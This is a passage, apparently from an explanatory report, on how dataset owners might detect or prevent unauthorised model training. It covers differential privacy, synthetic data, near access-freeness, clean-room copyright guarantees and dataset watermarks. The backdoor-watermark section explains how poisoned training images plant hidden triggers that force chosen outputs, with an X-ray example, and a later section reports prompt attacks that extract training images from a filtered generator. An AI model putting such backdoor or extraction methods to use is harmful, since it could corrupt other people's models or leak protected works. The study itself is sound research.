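At ε = 1, a test that falsely implicates one innocent trainer in 100 would miss at least 97% of the photographs the company did use. An infringer could therefore use DP-SGD to undermine the owner's tests while presenting it to the public as a privacy measure.

Real membership tests often detect less than the theoretical limit allows. Erlingsson and colleagues attacked simple classifiers trained on shopping records, allowing 5% false positives. At ε = 1, the attack caught 5.6% of members, compared with a theoretical maximum of 13.6% and the 5% it would have caught by chance. At ε = 10, it caught 7.8%. The protection also reduced the classifier's training accuracy to 14% of the unprotected level at ε = 1 and 71% at ε = 10. The attack was a basic one from before 2019, and an owner today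 could do better, but could not exceed the theoretical maximum.

The formula applies to a test of one photograph, but the group can test 100,000. Suppose its test flags 1% of photographs that a classifier wasn't trained on and, because of DP, only 1.2% of those it was trained on. The group would expect about 1,000 flags if the company didn't train on the collection and about 1,200 if it did. If the flags were independent, the total would have a standard deviation of about 31, so an excess of 200 would be more than six standard deviations. DP doesn't rule out such evidence, because the total depends on the whole collection, for which the group-privacy bound is useless.

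This test has two statistical weaknesses. The flags all come from the same classifier, so they aren't fully independent. The group would also need to know the false-positive rate very precisely, because a classifier that wasn't trained on the photographs but happened to flag 1.2% would appear to have been trained on them. Marking the photographs before release would give the group better control over the result to expect from a classifier that wasn't trained on them.

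### Marks shared by thousands of records

Group privacy suggests that a mark spread over thousands of photographs can survive DP training. The arithmetic of DP-SGD shows why in the earlier setting, with *C* = 1, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps. A photograph appears in about 1% of the batches, or 100 of them. Each time, it can push the network by at most 1 in the direction of its own distinctive features, so its total push is at most 100. The noise in that direction accumulates to about 4 × √10,000 = 400, which is enough to hide the photograph's push.

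Now suppose that 5,000 photographs carry the same mark, and that the network can use it to predict a label. About 50 of them appear in every batch. If their gradients all pointed the same way, their total push over the whole run could reach 500,000, while the noise would still be 400. The actual push would be smaller, because gradients don't align perfectly and they shrink once the network has learned the mark. But even 1% of that maximum would be more than 12 times the noise. A mark on only one or two photographs should disappear, since its total push could reach at most 200.

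Language models show the same pattern with facts. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in a single training sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by controlling how often a fact occurred in the training data. A model trained with DP learned a fact only after it had occurred several times. Under their stricter privacy settings, the model failed to learn facts even at much higher frequencies, so repetition does not guarantee that a mark will survive. Marks on thousands of records should remain detectable at the values of ε that trainers use, and should fail mainly when the noise is so great that the model learns little of anything. Researchers can test this prediction by training a model on a marked dataset with DP-SGD.

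### Adding noise to each record before release

The group could avoid depending on the company by applying DP itself before publishing. The oldest method, randomised response, dates from the 1960s, when survey researchers used it for embarrassing questions. Each respondent flips coins in private, and the outcome decides whether they give the true answer or a random one. Nobody can be sure that a particular answer is true, but the researcher can still estimate the proportion of respondents whose true answer is yes.

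Adding noise to every record makes a count much less accurate than adding noise to the total. If the group randomised the yes-or-no label "goldfinch" for each of its 100,000 photographs at ε = 1, its estimate of the number of goldfinches would typically be off by about 300. Laplace noise added to the total at the same ε has a standard deviation of 1.4.

The damage increases with the number of possible answers. With *K* options, randomised response gives the true one with probability

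e^ε / (*K* − 1 + e^ε).

Cyffers calculates this for a choice among 3,790 emoji. At ε = ln 3 (about 1.1), a yes-or-no answer is true 75% of the time, but the reported emoji is wrong 99.92% of the time. For the bird group's 200 species at ε = 1, only 1.3% of the labels would be correct.

The problem is far worse for photographs because so many different ones are possible. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values between 0 and 255. To make any two such pictures hard to tell apart at ε = 1, the group could add Laplace noise to every value, with a scale equal to the largest possible total difference between the pictures, which is 150,528 × 255, or about 38 million. Even a picture reduced to 64 grey squares would need noise with a scale of 16,320.

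Methods that leave a recognisable picture must offer weaker privacy guarantees, for example by hiding only changes to a small part of the image. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, describe one such method, which divides an image into cells, averages each cell and adds Laplace noise to the averages. They note that researchers working on such methods measure how well the images resist re-identification rather than how accurately a classifier can learn from them.

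Li and colleagues also object that DP hinders a dataset's normal functions. This objection is therefore sound when noise is added to each record. The noise would also affect the company and a permitted researcher equally.

### Publishing synthetic data

A better method is to publish artificial records that resemble the originals. The group would train an image generator on its photographs with DP-SGD, generate 100,000 new pictures and publish those instead. The group would not have to rely on the trainer to cooperate, because it runs DP-SGD itself. The method also needs much less noise than changing each photograph separately, since the generator learns from what many photographs have in common.

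In a recent measurement for text, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, to write a Wikipedia article from its title. They trained it on 20,355 articles and tested it on science and AI articles too recent to have been in GPT-J's original training data. A program then split each generated article into separate claims and checked them against the real article.

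| Training | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9% | 52.1% |

For the AI articles, DP at ε = 8 removed the model's entire gain from fine-tuning, though the difference from the original model is small enough to be chance. Human readers noticed a bigger effect than the program did. In the better AI articles, they found that the source supported 54% of claims without DP and 32% with DP at ε = 16. Ramesh and colleagues did not train further models on the synthetic text, so these figures describe only the quality of the text itself.

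Even perfect synthetic data would not stop unauthorised training. Anyone can train any number of models on the published pictures without weakening the DP guarantee, because of the post-processing property. Data protectors consider this a major advantage, because a hospital can release synthetic scans without supervising what people do with them. For the bird group, it means the company can download the synthetic pictures and build its classifier without breaking the DP guarantee.

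Synthetic data could still be useful to an owner who has not yet published the originals. A picture agency might release synthetic images to everyone and sell access to the real photographs, and the synthetic images' lower quality would give customers a reason to pay. The agency would then rely on access control, through a contract and a login, to protect the photographs.

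## Can differential privacy stop a model from copying protected works?

Suppose the company has also trained an image generator on the bird collection, since a classifier can't produce copies. A photographer whose picture is in the collection might complain that the company trained on it without permission, and that the generator gives customers near-copies of it. DP doesn't address the complaint about training, because the company uses the picture whether or not it adds noise. It might address the complaint about copies, because it limits how much any one picture can affect what the generator produces.

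Suppose a generator that never saw a particular picture would produce a near-copy by accident with probability one in a trillion. Under differential privacy, a generator trained on that picture would do so with probability at most e^ε times as high, plus δ. At ε = 1, that is less than three in a trillion, plus δ.

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) derive the corresponding limit for text in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*. An attacker knows the start of a passage, may send a language model any number of prompts, and then submits a list of guesses at the rest. Suppose the best such list would succeed with probability *g* if the passage were not in the training data. Under DP with δ = 0, including the passage can raise that probability to at most e^ε × *g*. The limit is useful only if the passage is hard to guess, which a long piece of original writing normally is.

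Repeated copies weaken this limit too, because of group privacy. At ε = 2, if *g* is one in a trillion, ten copies in the training data raise the limit to about one in 2,000, and 14 copies remove it. These figures are for the worst case. Che and colleagues prove that, for a related measure of memorisation, the true limit for two or more copies is lower than multiplying ε by the number of copies suggests.

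In practice, differential privacy (DP) seems to prevent copying well. Google's researchers gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and compared its continuations with the next 50 tokens. They found no exact matches and none within 10% of the original. Every Gemma model trained without DP reproduced some passages. Google's guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records, although some documents could appear up to seven times. At ε = 2, seven copies could raise the probability of an output by a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million, so the test result is better than the guarantee alone suggests.

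### Near access-freeness

DP restricts the whole trained network, but a customer who wants to avoid infringement cares only about its outputs. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposes a condition on outputs alone, called near access-freeness (NAF). It is based on US law, under which a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to a work and produced something substantially similar. NAF requires a model's outputs to stay close to those of a "safe" model that had no access to the work. The paper explicitly leaves aside whether the training was lawful.

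Let *p*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model answers prompt *x* with output *y*, and let safe_*c* be a model trained without the protected work *c*. In its strictest version, the model is *k*-near access-free if, for every prompt, output and protected work,

*p*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^*k* × safe_*c*(*y*|*x*).

Adding up this inequality over all outputs that are substantially similar to *c* gives

*p*(copy of *c* | *x*) ≤ 2^*k* × safe_*c*(copy of *c* | *x*).

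The number *k* is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the permitted probability. Suppose the safe model would produce a near-copy of the photographer's goldfinch once in a trillion attempts. With *k* = 10, the factor is 1,024, so the company's generator may produce one at most about once in a billion attempts. With *k* = 20, the limit is about once in a million, and with *k* = 40, the generator could produce one every time without violating the inequality.

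Training a separate safe model for each of 100,000 photographs would be absurdly expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the dataset in half and train one model on each half. If every work appears only once, one of the two models is safe for it. They then combine the models, *q*₁ and *q*₂, by taking the lower of their two probabilities for each output and rescaling so that the results add up to 1:

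*p*(*y*|*x*) = min{*q*₁(*y*|*x*), *q*₂(*y*|*x*)} / *Z*(*x*).

Suppose each model reproduces a different memorised photograph half the time and otherwise draws from the same range of ordinary bird pictures. Neither model produces the other's photograph, so the lower of the two models' probabilities is zero for each photograph, and the combined model never produces either. The ordinary pictures keep a total probability of one half, and rescaling doubles this to 1. In this example, *k* is 1. If a work appears up to *m* times, the developer can split the dataset into *m* + 1 parts so that at least one part lacks it.

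This method adds no noise to training, and it allows a network that DP forbids. A model could store the entire training set in its weights and still be near access-free, as long as it never output anything too close to a protected work. Vyas and colleagues think this is appropriate for copyright. A few leaked bits are unlikely to amount to a copy of a novel, even though they can reveal a medical diagnosis.

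To test the idea, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10, until the copies made up about 2% of the training set. An ordinary generator trained on this set reproduced both pictures. They then rejected any output that was far more likely under this generator than under at least one of two models, each trained on half the data. The filter removed 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. However, the guarantee had a *k* of about 501, which means the filtered generator could be up to 2^501 times (a 151-digit number) as likely as a safe model to produce a given picture. Vyas and colleagues argue that the limit is still tiny, because a safe model would produce any particular CIFAR-10 picture with a probability of only about 2^−7680. But that figure covers only copies that match in every pixel. Slightly altered copies can also infringe, and they don't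 estimate how often a safe model would produce one.

### Can copyright be reduced to privacy?

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2024) criticises both NAF and an earlier proposal to use DP itself as a test of copying. It argues that privacy methods try to limit the influence of each record, whereas copyright law permits, and even encourages, a great deal of influence.

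A generative model may freely use works whose copyright has expired, as well as ideas, facts and methods from works still under copyright. In *Nash v. CBS*, a court let the broadcaster use a writer's theory about the gangster John Dillinger, and the evidence for it, because copyright doesn't protect facts. Differential privacy is stricter about facts, since a model trained with it may fail to learn one found in only one book. Even copying protected expression can be lawful. The US Supreme Court accepted that 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use although it took significant parts of the song.

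A developer might try to allow parodies of a song by choosing a safe model for it that was trained on the song and learned to parody it without infringing. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that this fails because the final model must also stay close to the safe model for every other protected work. If the safe model for an unrelated novel never learned from the song, it will give the parody almost no probability, and the final model can give it at most 2^*k* times as much. The final model can therefore have a realistic chance of producing the parody only if all the safe models have learned from the song.

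Their other objection is that the privacy approach can miss real infringement. Andy Warhol made 16 works from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. A generator trained on Warhol's portraits could reproduce Goldsmith's protected expression without being trained on her photograph. Removing the photograph from the training data would change very little, so comparing models trained with and without it would wrongly suggest that the generator was safe. Vyas and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested grouping related works, but they expected the grouping to be approximate.

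These objections rule out NAF or DP as a legal test of infringement, but they matter less to a developer who only wants to make infringement unlikely. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, calls the idea of reducing copyright to privacy a straw man and looks for conditions that are sufficient to prevent copying. A rule that blocks some lawful parodies can still prevent copying, although it is stricter than necessary. The Warhol example is a more serious problem for the developer because there the rule lets an infringing copy through.

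Near access-freeness (NAF) is also less connected to legal access than its name suggests. Cohen cites Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument that a copier can't escape liability by showing that it would have copied the work from somewhere else. A company that trained its generator on a photograph had access to that photograph, so any legal benefit of NAF has to come from making similar outputs rare.

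### How near access-free models can still copy

Cohen proves that even this benefit can disappear. The first construction uses a training program that files each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. When a user types in the description, the model returns the work. For example, if only one photograph in the collection fits "a goldfinch on a red watering can in the snow", a user who types that phrase gets that photograph.

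Suppose two models are each trained on half of a dataset, and a photograph appears in only one half. The model trained on that half returns the photograph with probability 1. The other model gives every possible image a tiny probability, say 10^−30 for the photograph. The combined model takes the lower of the two probabilities for each image, which is 10^−30 for the photograph and zero for everything else, and rescales them to sum to 1. It therefore returns the photograph every time.

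This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because their combined model has a different *k* for each prompt. Here *k* is about 100 bits, which is large enough to make the guarantee worthless. Requiring one small *k* for all prompts doesn't solve the problem, because Cohen's second construction spreads the copying over many prompts. In it, a safe model answers every prompt with 0 or 1 at random, and the other model answers prompt number *j* with the *j*th binary digit of the training set. The other model gives the correct digit with probability 1, compared with one half for the safe model, so *k* is exactly 1. A user who works through the prompts in order can reassemble the whole dataset. DP training doesn't have this weakness, because its guarantee covers the network itself and therefore any number of prompts.

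These models are artificial, built only to prove a point, and Cohen accepts that NAF may be useful in many natural settings. Some evidence of copying in more realistic settings comes from an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, which Cohen discusses, on an image generator with a NAF-style filter. Given a picture's original caption, the generator copied the picture in 0.40% of single attempts, and repeated attempts raised the success rate to 13.64%. With specially optimised prompts, the rates were 8.52% for single attempts and 77.36% for repeated ones. The filter differed from the one Vyas and colleagues analysed, so their theorem does not directly apply to it.

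### Clean-room protection

Cohen's alternative is named after a practice in reverse engineering. To make a compatible product, a company gives its engineers a description of what the original does but keeps its code from them. Any similarity in their version then can't be the result of copying.

Cohen applies this idea to a person who uses a generative model. The definition compares the real model with a clean-room model, trained after the developer removes a protected work and everything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, whichever work is removed, they have a probability of at most β of using the clean-room model to produce something substantially similar to that work or to a protected work that was never in the data. The user may know the works from elsewhere and may send any number of prompts. Training gives (κ, β)-clean-room protection if every β-blameless user has a probability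 of at most κ of copying any protected work with the real model. Someone who pastes in a poem and asks the model to repeat it is not blameless, since they would get the poem from the clean-room model too.

DP provides this protection if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given protected work. A work counts as deriving from itself, so a golden dataset may contain the *Abbey Road* album cover or a parody of it, but not both. It may contain any number of *Mona Lisa* parodies, because that painting is out of copyright.

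The proof has four steps.

1. Choose a protected work. In a golden dataset, removing everything derived from it removes at most one item, so the real dataset and the clean-room dataset are neighbours in the sense of DP.
2. By the definition of DP, any result is at most e^ε times as likely with the real dataset, plus δ. Because of post-processing, this includes whatever the user makes after a long exchange with the model.
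3. A blameless user would copy the chosen work with probability at most β in the clean room, and therefore with probability at most e^ε × β + δ in reality.
4. Add up this limit over all *N* protected works from which items in the dataset derive, and add β for protected works with no connection to the dataset.

The result is

κ = (*N*e^ε + 1)β + *N*δ.

Suppose each of the 100,000 bird photographs is a separate protected work, with ε = 1, β = 10^−9 and δ = 10^−10. The user's risk of copying any of them is then at most about 0.028%. At ε = 8, this limit rises to about 30%. With δ = 10^−5, a common choice for a dataset of this size, *N*δ alone equals 1, so the limit is useless. Cohen regards the multiplication by *N* as far too pessimistic, since a user who wants a realistic bird is in no danger of copying *The Cat in the Hat*.

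Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen conjectures that a careful person could achieve a β of 10^−6 or 10^−9, but admits that the only good argument for this is that people manage to avoid copying every day.

### Why golden datasets are rare

Ordinary deduplication software finds identical or nearly identical files. To make a golden dataset, someone also has to decide whether two items derive from the same earlier work, which may not be in the dataset. The bird group, for example, might contain a painting and a greeting card based on the same magazine photograph. Someone would need to know the magazine to find the connection, and would need legal judgement to decide whether it matters.

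Near-identical originals cause a related problem. If a photographer contributed ten frames from one burst and the developer removed one, a generator could still learn the picture from the other nine. The clean-room model would then often produce something very like the missing frame, so even a careful user would have a high β.

Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to pretrain a foundation model is "hopeless". A developer could instead use a golden dataset for fine-tuning, but the guarantee wouldn't cover works the model had already learned. VaultGemma doesn't meet the condition because some of its training documents were repeated, and because its guarantee covers short sequences, while a novel fills more than a hundred of them.

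### What each approach costs

A model trained with DP is automatically near access-free (NAF), with a *k* that follows from ε. In *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) compared this route with combining two half-trained models. They trained a small, four-million-parameter network to predict the next word in posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The combined model got 22.6% of words right, compared with 22.2% for an unprotected one, so its protection caused essentially no loss of accuracy. DP training, by contrast, "costs significantly when used to ensure NAF", they concluded.

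The method that takes less compute gives the developer less control. A developer using DP can choose ε in advance, whereas *k* depends on how much the two models, each trained on half the data, disagree. When Chen and colleagues set the rejection threshold to 1 bit, *k* stayed above 1 for most prompts, because rejecting some outputs makes the remaining ones more likely. In a test with GPT-2, their estimate of *k* grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

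*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) reports results for much larger models. It pairs a powerful language model with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Before each token, the software mixes the two models' predictions by multiplying powers of their probabilities. If only two next words are possible, and the powerful model gives a memorised word 98% while the small one gives it 2%, an equal mix gives each word 50%. The software follows the powerful model as closely as a fixed budget of bits allows, and starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like something the powerful model has memorised.

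He and colleagues tested this on extracts from 16 copyrighted novels, using Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and a safe model with 1.8 billion. They measured how much more the large model copied than the safe one, and looked for settings that removed at least 75% of the difference. At the best of these settings, 53% of the factual claims in generated biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. Text generation took about 1.1 times as long, and the large model needed no retraining. Instructing the large model not to reproduce copyrighted text hardly reduced copying.

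That is a much smaller sacrifice than VaultGemma's, but He and colleagues did not test a DP-trained model, and their guarantee is weaker. Their main version limits only the average number of bits by which the output departs from the safe model, so a particular text can still be more than 2^*k* times as likely as it is under the safe model. Each new prompt also gets a fresh budget, so the method does not rule out the repeated questioning that Cohen's second construction exploits.

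### Who benefits

Cohen's work begins with a user who fears infringing copyright unknowingly. A designer who asks the company's generator for a goldfinch cannot practically compare the result with every photograph in its training data. Fewer accidental copies would protect the designer and reduce the company's exposure to claims. Cohen also proposes that the provider pay for infringement if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts could establish by examining the data. The photographer also benefits to the extent that the generator stops producing substitutes for her picture.

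These methods don't help the bird group if it objects to the training itself. The company can train on all 100,000 photographs, apply DP or filter the outputs, and sell a generator that never reproduces any of them. The methods may even weaken the group's position, because they are designed to prevent recognisable copies, which are among the clearest signs an outsider can get that a model trained on a particular picture.

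## Which marks survive training?

An ordinary watermark rarely changes a classifier's answers, because a pattern that appears in every photograph doesn't help a network predict the label. The researchers who reject encryption, digital watermarking and differential privacy propose a dataset watermark that appears only in pictures with a certain label. A network that responds to this pattern makes fewer errors in training, so ordinary training teaches it to respond.

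### Backdoor watermarks

The idea comes from computer security, where a backdoor is a hidden association that an attacker plants in a network through its training data. A secret pattern, called the trigger, then makes the network give an answer the attacker has chosen. Li and colleagues suggested in 2020 that dataset owners could use backdoors too, and set out the full procedure in their 2022 paper on black-box verification. The bird group would follow these steps.

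1. Choose a trigger, such as a small cross in the corner of the picture, and a target label, such as "goldfinch".
2. Pick 10% of the photographs at random, add the cross to each and change its label to "goldfinch".
3. Publish these 10,000 photographs together with the 90,000 unaltered ones, and keep the trigger secret.
4. Take 100 new photographs of other species, make a copy of each with the cross, and submit both versions to the company's classifier.
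5. For each pair, subtract the plain picture's goldfinch probability from the stamped picture's, and run a statistical test on the 100 differences.

The stamped herons, robins and owls share only the cross, so a network must learn that a cross means "goldfinch" to match their labels. The trigger can also be faint. In the blended version, the owner mixes 20% of the trigger with 80% of the picture, so a pixel with brightness 100 under a white part of the trigger becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131.

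The test in step 5 is a paired t-test. To avoid counting small rises, Li and colleagues first subtract a margin τ, which they set to 0.2. Suppose the goldfinch probability rises by 0.72 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across the 100 pairs. The test statistic is then

(0.72 − 0.2) / (0.4 / √100) = 13,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 10⁻²³. A classifier that never saw the dataset should treat the cross as clutter. Its average rise would be close to zero, well below the margin, and the p-value close to 1.

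Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet that, like the bird collection, has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. They marked 10% of the images and tried two trigger shapes, each in a solid and a blended version. The table gives percentages. Trigger success is the share of stamped test images that the network assigned to the target label.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy without marks | Accuracy with marks | Trigger success |
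|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.1 | 91.3 to 91.9 | 94.9 to 100 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 91.7 | 90.8 to 91.6 | 94.4 to 100 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-18 | 85.7 | 84.3 to 84.7 | 82.8 to 99.7 |
| ImageNet subset, VGG-19 | 89.2 | 88.6 to 89.0 | 89.4 to 100 |

Marking the images lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. With 100 test images, the p-values for marked networks ranged from 10⁻²³ down to 10⁻¹⁸¹, while networks that were unmarked or marked with a different trigger all had a p-value of 1. Marking only 1% of the images still gave a high success rate in nearly all cases. The method also worked on film reviews and encyclopaedia entries, with a word or sentence as the trigger, and on graphs of social and scientific networks, with a small cluster of extra connections as the trigger. On one graph dataset, however, accuracy fell further, from 51.6% to 45.0%.

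The evidence is weaker if the company's interface returns only the name of a species. For that case, Li and colleagues used a different test, which ranks the class numbers that the classifier returns. Three of the eight p-values on the ImageNet subset were then between 0.014 and 0.018. They advise choosing a target label near the middle of the list of classes, which is awkward because the numbering of species is arbitrary. The group could instead count how many stamped images of other species the classifier labels as goldfinches. If an unrelated classifier makes that mistake on 1% of such images, the probability that it does so on ten or more out of 100 is below one in ten million.

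The false labels could also hinder permitted uses in ways that a network's accuracy doesn't show. If the collection has 530 real goldfinches, the 10,000 stamped photographs would make about 95% of its goldfinch labels wrong. A network can tell the two groups apart by the cross, but an ornithologist who counts labels or looks up goldfinches would get badly wrong results. Even if only 1% of the photographs were marked, the false goldfinches would outnumber the real ones by almost two to one.

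### How often the trigger has to work

Li and colleagues derived a condition for the test to succeed. Let *W* be the trigger's success rate, *m* the number of test images, and β an upper limit on the goldfinch probability of the plain pictures. Let *t* be the critical value of the t-distribution for the chosen significance level. The owner can establish the backdoor if

√(*m* − 1) × (*W* − β − τ) − *t* × √(*W* − *W*²) > 0.

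With 100 test images, β = 0.1, τ = 0.2 and a significance level of 5%, √99 is 9.95 and *t* is 1.66. A trigger that works 50% of the time passes, because 9.95 × 0.2 − 1.66 × 0.5 = 1.16. One that works 35% of the time fails, because 9.95 × 0.05 − 1.66 × 0.477 = −0.29. The cutoff, where the left side equals zero, is about 38%.

The required success rate is about 50% with 20 test images and about 32% with 1,000. It cannot fall below 30%, the sum of β and τ, however many images are used. Most of the measured success rates were above 94%, so the backdoor's success rate could drop by more than half before the test failed. The condition does not cover false accusations, which depend on how classifiers that were not trained on the marked data respond to the trigger.

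### The fault in honest users' models

A backdoor watermark works on every network trained on the dataset, including those of permitted researchers, so anyone who learns the trigger can make an honest user's network give the target answer. Li and colleagues raise this objection to their own earlier method in their paper on untargeted watermarks. The risk hardly matters in a bird classifier, but a network trained on marked chest X-rays might report a healthy lung whenever somebody adds a small cross to the scan. The trigger is also hard to keep secret, since an owner who goes to court will probably have to show it to the other side.

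One way to limit misuse of a mark is to give each stamped training image a random label. The network then learns to associate the stamp, a cross, with unpredictable labels, so an attacker can use it to cause an error but can't choose which one. The owner tests whether adding the cross lowers the probability of the correct label, using only images that the suspect network classifies correctly without it. On CIFAR-10, marked networks misclassified 92.3% of stamped images, close to the 90% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The average probability of the correct label fell by 0.76, with a p-value of 10⁻³⁶.

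Random labels still look wrong to anyone who inspects the dataset. A second version keeps every label correct and hides the mark in small pixel changes. To find these changes, the owner alternates between training a network on the altered dataset and adjusting the alterations to increase the network's errors and uncertainty. This mark is harder to notice but gives weaker evidence. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the p-value was 0.0032, compared with 10⁻¹⁰ for random labels. Accuracy also fell further, from 67.3% to 59.6%, compared with 62.6% for random labels.

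Guo and colleagues argue that untargeted marks are harmful too, because they make a network fail on pictures it would otherwise get right. Their domain watermark instead teaches the network to recognise pictures that an ordinary network would get wrong.

The owner first trains an image transformation that changes a picture's appearance so much that ordinary networks misclassify it, although its correct label stays the same. Because publishing transformed pictures would give the mark away, the owner instead makes faint changes to 10% of the ordinary training images and keeps their correct labels. These changes are chosen so that a network trained on the images also learns to handle transformed ones. The procedure also limits the network's improvement on other kinds of unusual pictures, to keep the skill specific to this dataset. To test a network, the owner submits plain and transformed versions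 of the same images and checks whether the network is nearly as confident about the transformed versions as about the plain ones.

On CIFAR-10, marked networks classified 90% of the transformed images correctly, compared with 13% for unmarked ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 58% and 6%. Guo and colleagues compared their mark with earlier ones under the same conditions. In the table, "response" is the percentage of marked test images that produced the behaviour the owner looks for.

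| Mark | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 response | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid trigger, one target label | 91.5 | 100 | 60.0 | 100 |
| Trigger, random labels | 91.5 | 84.5 | 56.1 | 84.1 |
| Untargeted, correct labels | 86.3 | 89.1 | 51.8 | 81.2 |
| Domain watermark | 90.9 | 90.5 | 59.1 | 58.1 |

The domain watermark gives a weaker signal on Tiny-ImageNet because the network classifies only 59% of ordinary pictures correctly and is unlikely to do better on transformed ones. The p-value was still about 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁵⁴ on CIFAR-10. For the bird group, this looks like the best of the four, since it leaves the labels usable and introduces no fault into anyone's classifier. Its weakness is that an unusually robust classifier might also get the transformed pictures right without having been trained on the dataset.

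### Radioactive data

In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) also leave the labels unchanged. They put the mark in the features, the list of numbers that a typical classifier computes from a picture. ResNet-18 uses 512 features. The classifier scores each class by multiplying the features by that class's weights and adding up the products. For each species, the group draws a secret random direction *u* in this 512-dimensional space. It then adjusts the pixels of some goldfinch photographs, within a strict limit, until its own network produces features shifted along the goldfinch direction. When the company trains on these photographs, its classifier learns to associate the shift with the label "goldfinch", so the goldfinch weights *w* tilt towards *u*.

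The owner measures the tilt by the cosine of the angle between *u* and *w*, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two unrelated directions in 512 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512 ≈ 0.044, so a cosine of 0.2 would be about 4.5 standard deviations from the average. This calculation holds for any network that wasn't trained on the marked data, however its maker trained it, because the owner chose *u* randomly and in secret.

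A network that the company trains from scratch arranges its features differently from the group's network. Sablayrolles and colleagues therefore run the same unmarked pictures through both networks and estimate a matrix that converts one network's features into the other's. They then combine the p-values of all the classes with Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln *p*. Two classes with *p* = 0.05 each give a combined value of about 0.017. Even if each of the 200 species gave a p-value of 0.3, the combined value would be about 0.003.

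When 1% of ImageNet was marked, the test on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴, and the network's accuracy didn't noticeably change. The mark also carried over to other architectures. At 1%, the p-value was about 10⁻⁷ for ResNet-50, but the evidence was weaker for VGG-16, at 0.007. Randomly cropping the images during training made the mark stronger, possibly because the network sees many crops that all carry the same shift. Sablayrolles and colleagues also ran the test on two public networks that had never seen marked data, and neither result was significant (p-values of 0.15 and 0.51).

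All these results require the network's weights, which the bird group doesn't have. With black-box access, the owner can compare the network's errors on marked and unmarked pictures, but this worked only when at least 20% of the training set carried the mark. The owner can also train a copy of the network on the network's outputs and examine the copy's weights. This method needed 2% of the training set to be marked to reach a p-value of 10⁻³. It also required the probabilities for every class and a very large number of queries. The 1% figure therefore applies only when a company publishes its weights or a court orders it to hand them over.

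### Marks in text

The owner of a text can hide a mark in the choice between words that fit equally well. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a widely used scheme for this. A language model rewrites the owner's documents, and before each token the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens, so the rewritten text contains more of them than chance would produce. The lists change with the context, so readers don't see the same words favoured throughout.

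To test a text, the owner recreates the lists with the key and counts the green tokens. If the lists are equally long, an unmarked text of 1,000 tokens should have about 500 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½) = 15.8. A count of 560 is 3.8 standard deviations above 500, which gives a p-value of about 0.00007.

A model trained on watermarked text can pick up the mark and reproduce it in its own writing. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that models can learn to produce text with a highly detectable mark. However, marks that distort the text very little take many examples to learn, and fine-tuning the model on normal text can remove a learned mark. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) examines what happens when a developer fine-tunes a model on the output of another company's watermarked model. This training was detectable,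 whereas training on unmarked output was difficult to detect in the most realistic conditions. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, reports p-values below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked.

*Leave No TRACE* (2025) applies the method to datasets. The owner rewrites the whole dataset with a private key, publishes the rewritten version and later scores the suspect model's answers. The score covers only tokens where several words were plausible, because a word dictated by the context gives no evidence about the key. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 tokens meet this condition and 60% of them are green, while half of the other 800 are green. The full text then has 520 green tokens, which is 1.3 standard deviations above the 500 expected by chance. The 200 tokens alone include 120 green ones, which is 2.8 standard deviations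 above the expected 100.

Rewriting every sentence suits a collection of product descriptions better than a collection of letters or poems, whose exact wording researchers want to study. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) make smaller edits that preserve the text's meaning. They choose random pairs of words and edit the text so that the words in each pair appear together more often. A model fine-tuned on the text then tends to use the paired words together more often too. In tests with four models and three datasets, they detected the mark from generated text alone at *p* < 0.01, even when marked data made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens. They also prove a limit on the method's false positives.

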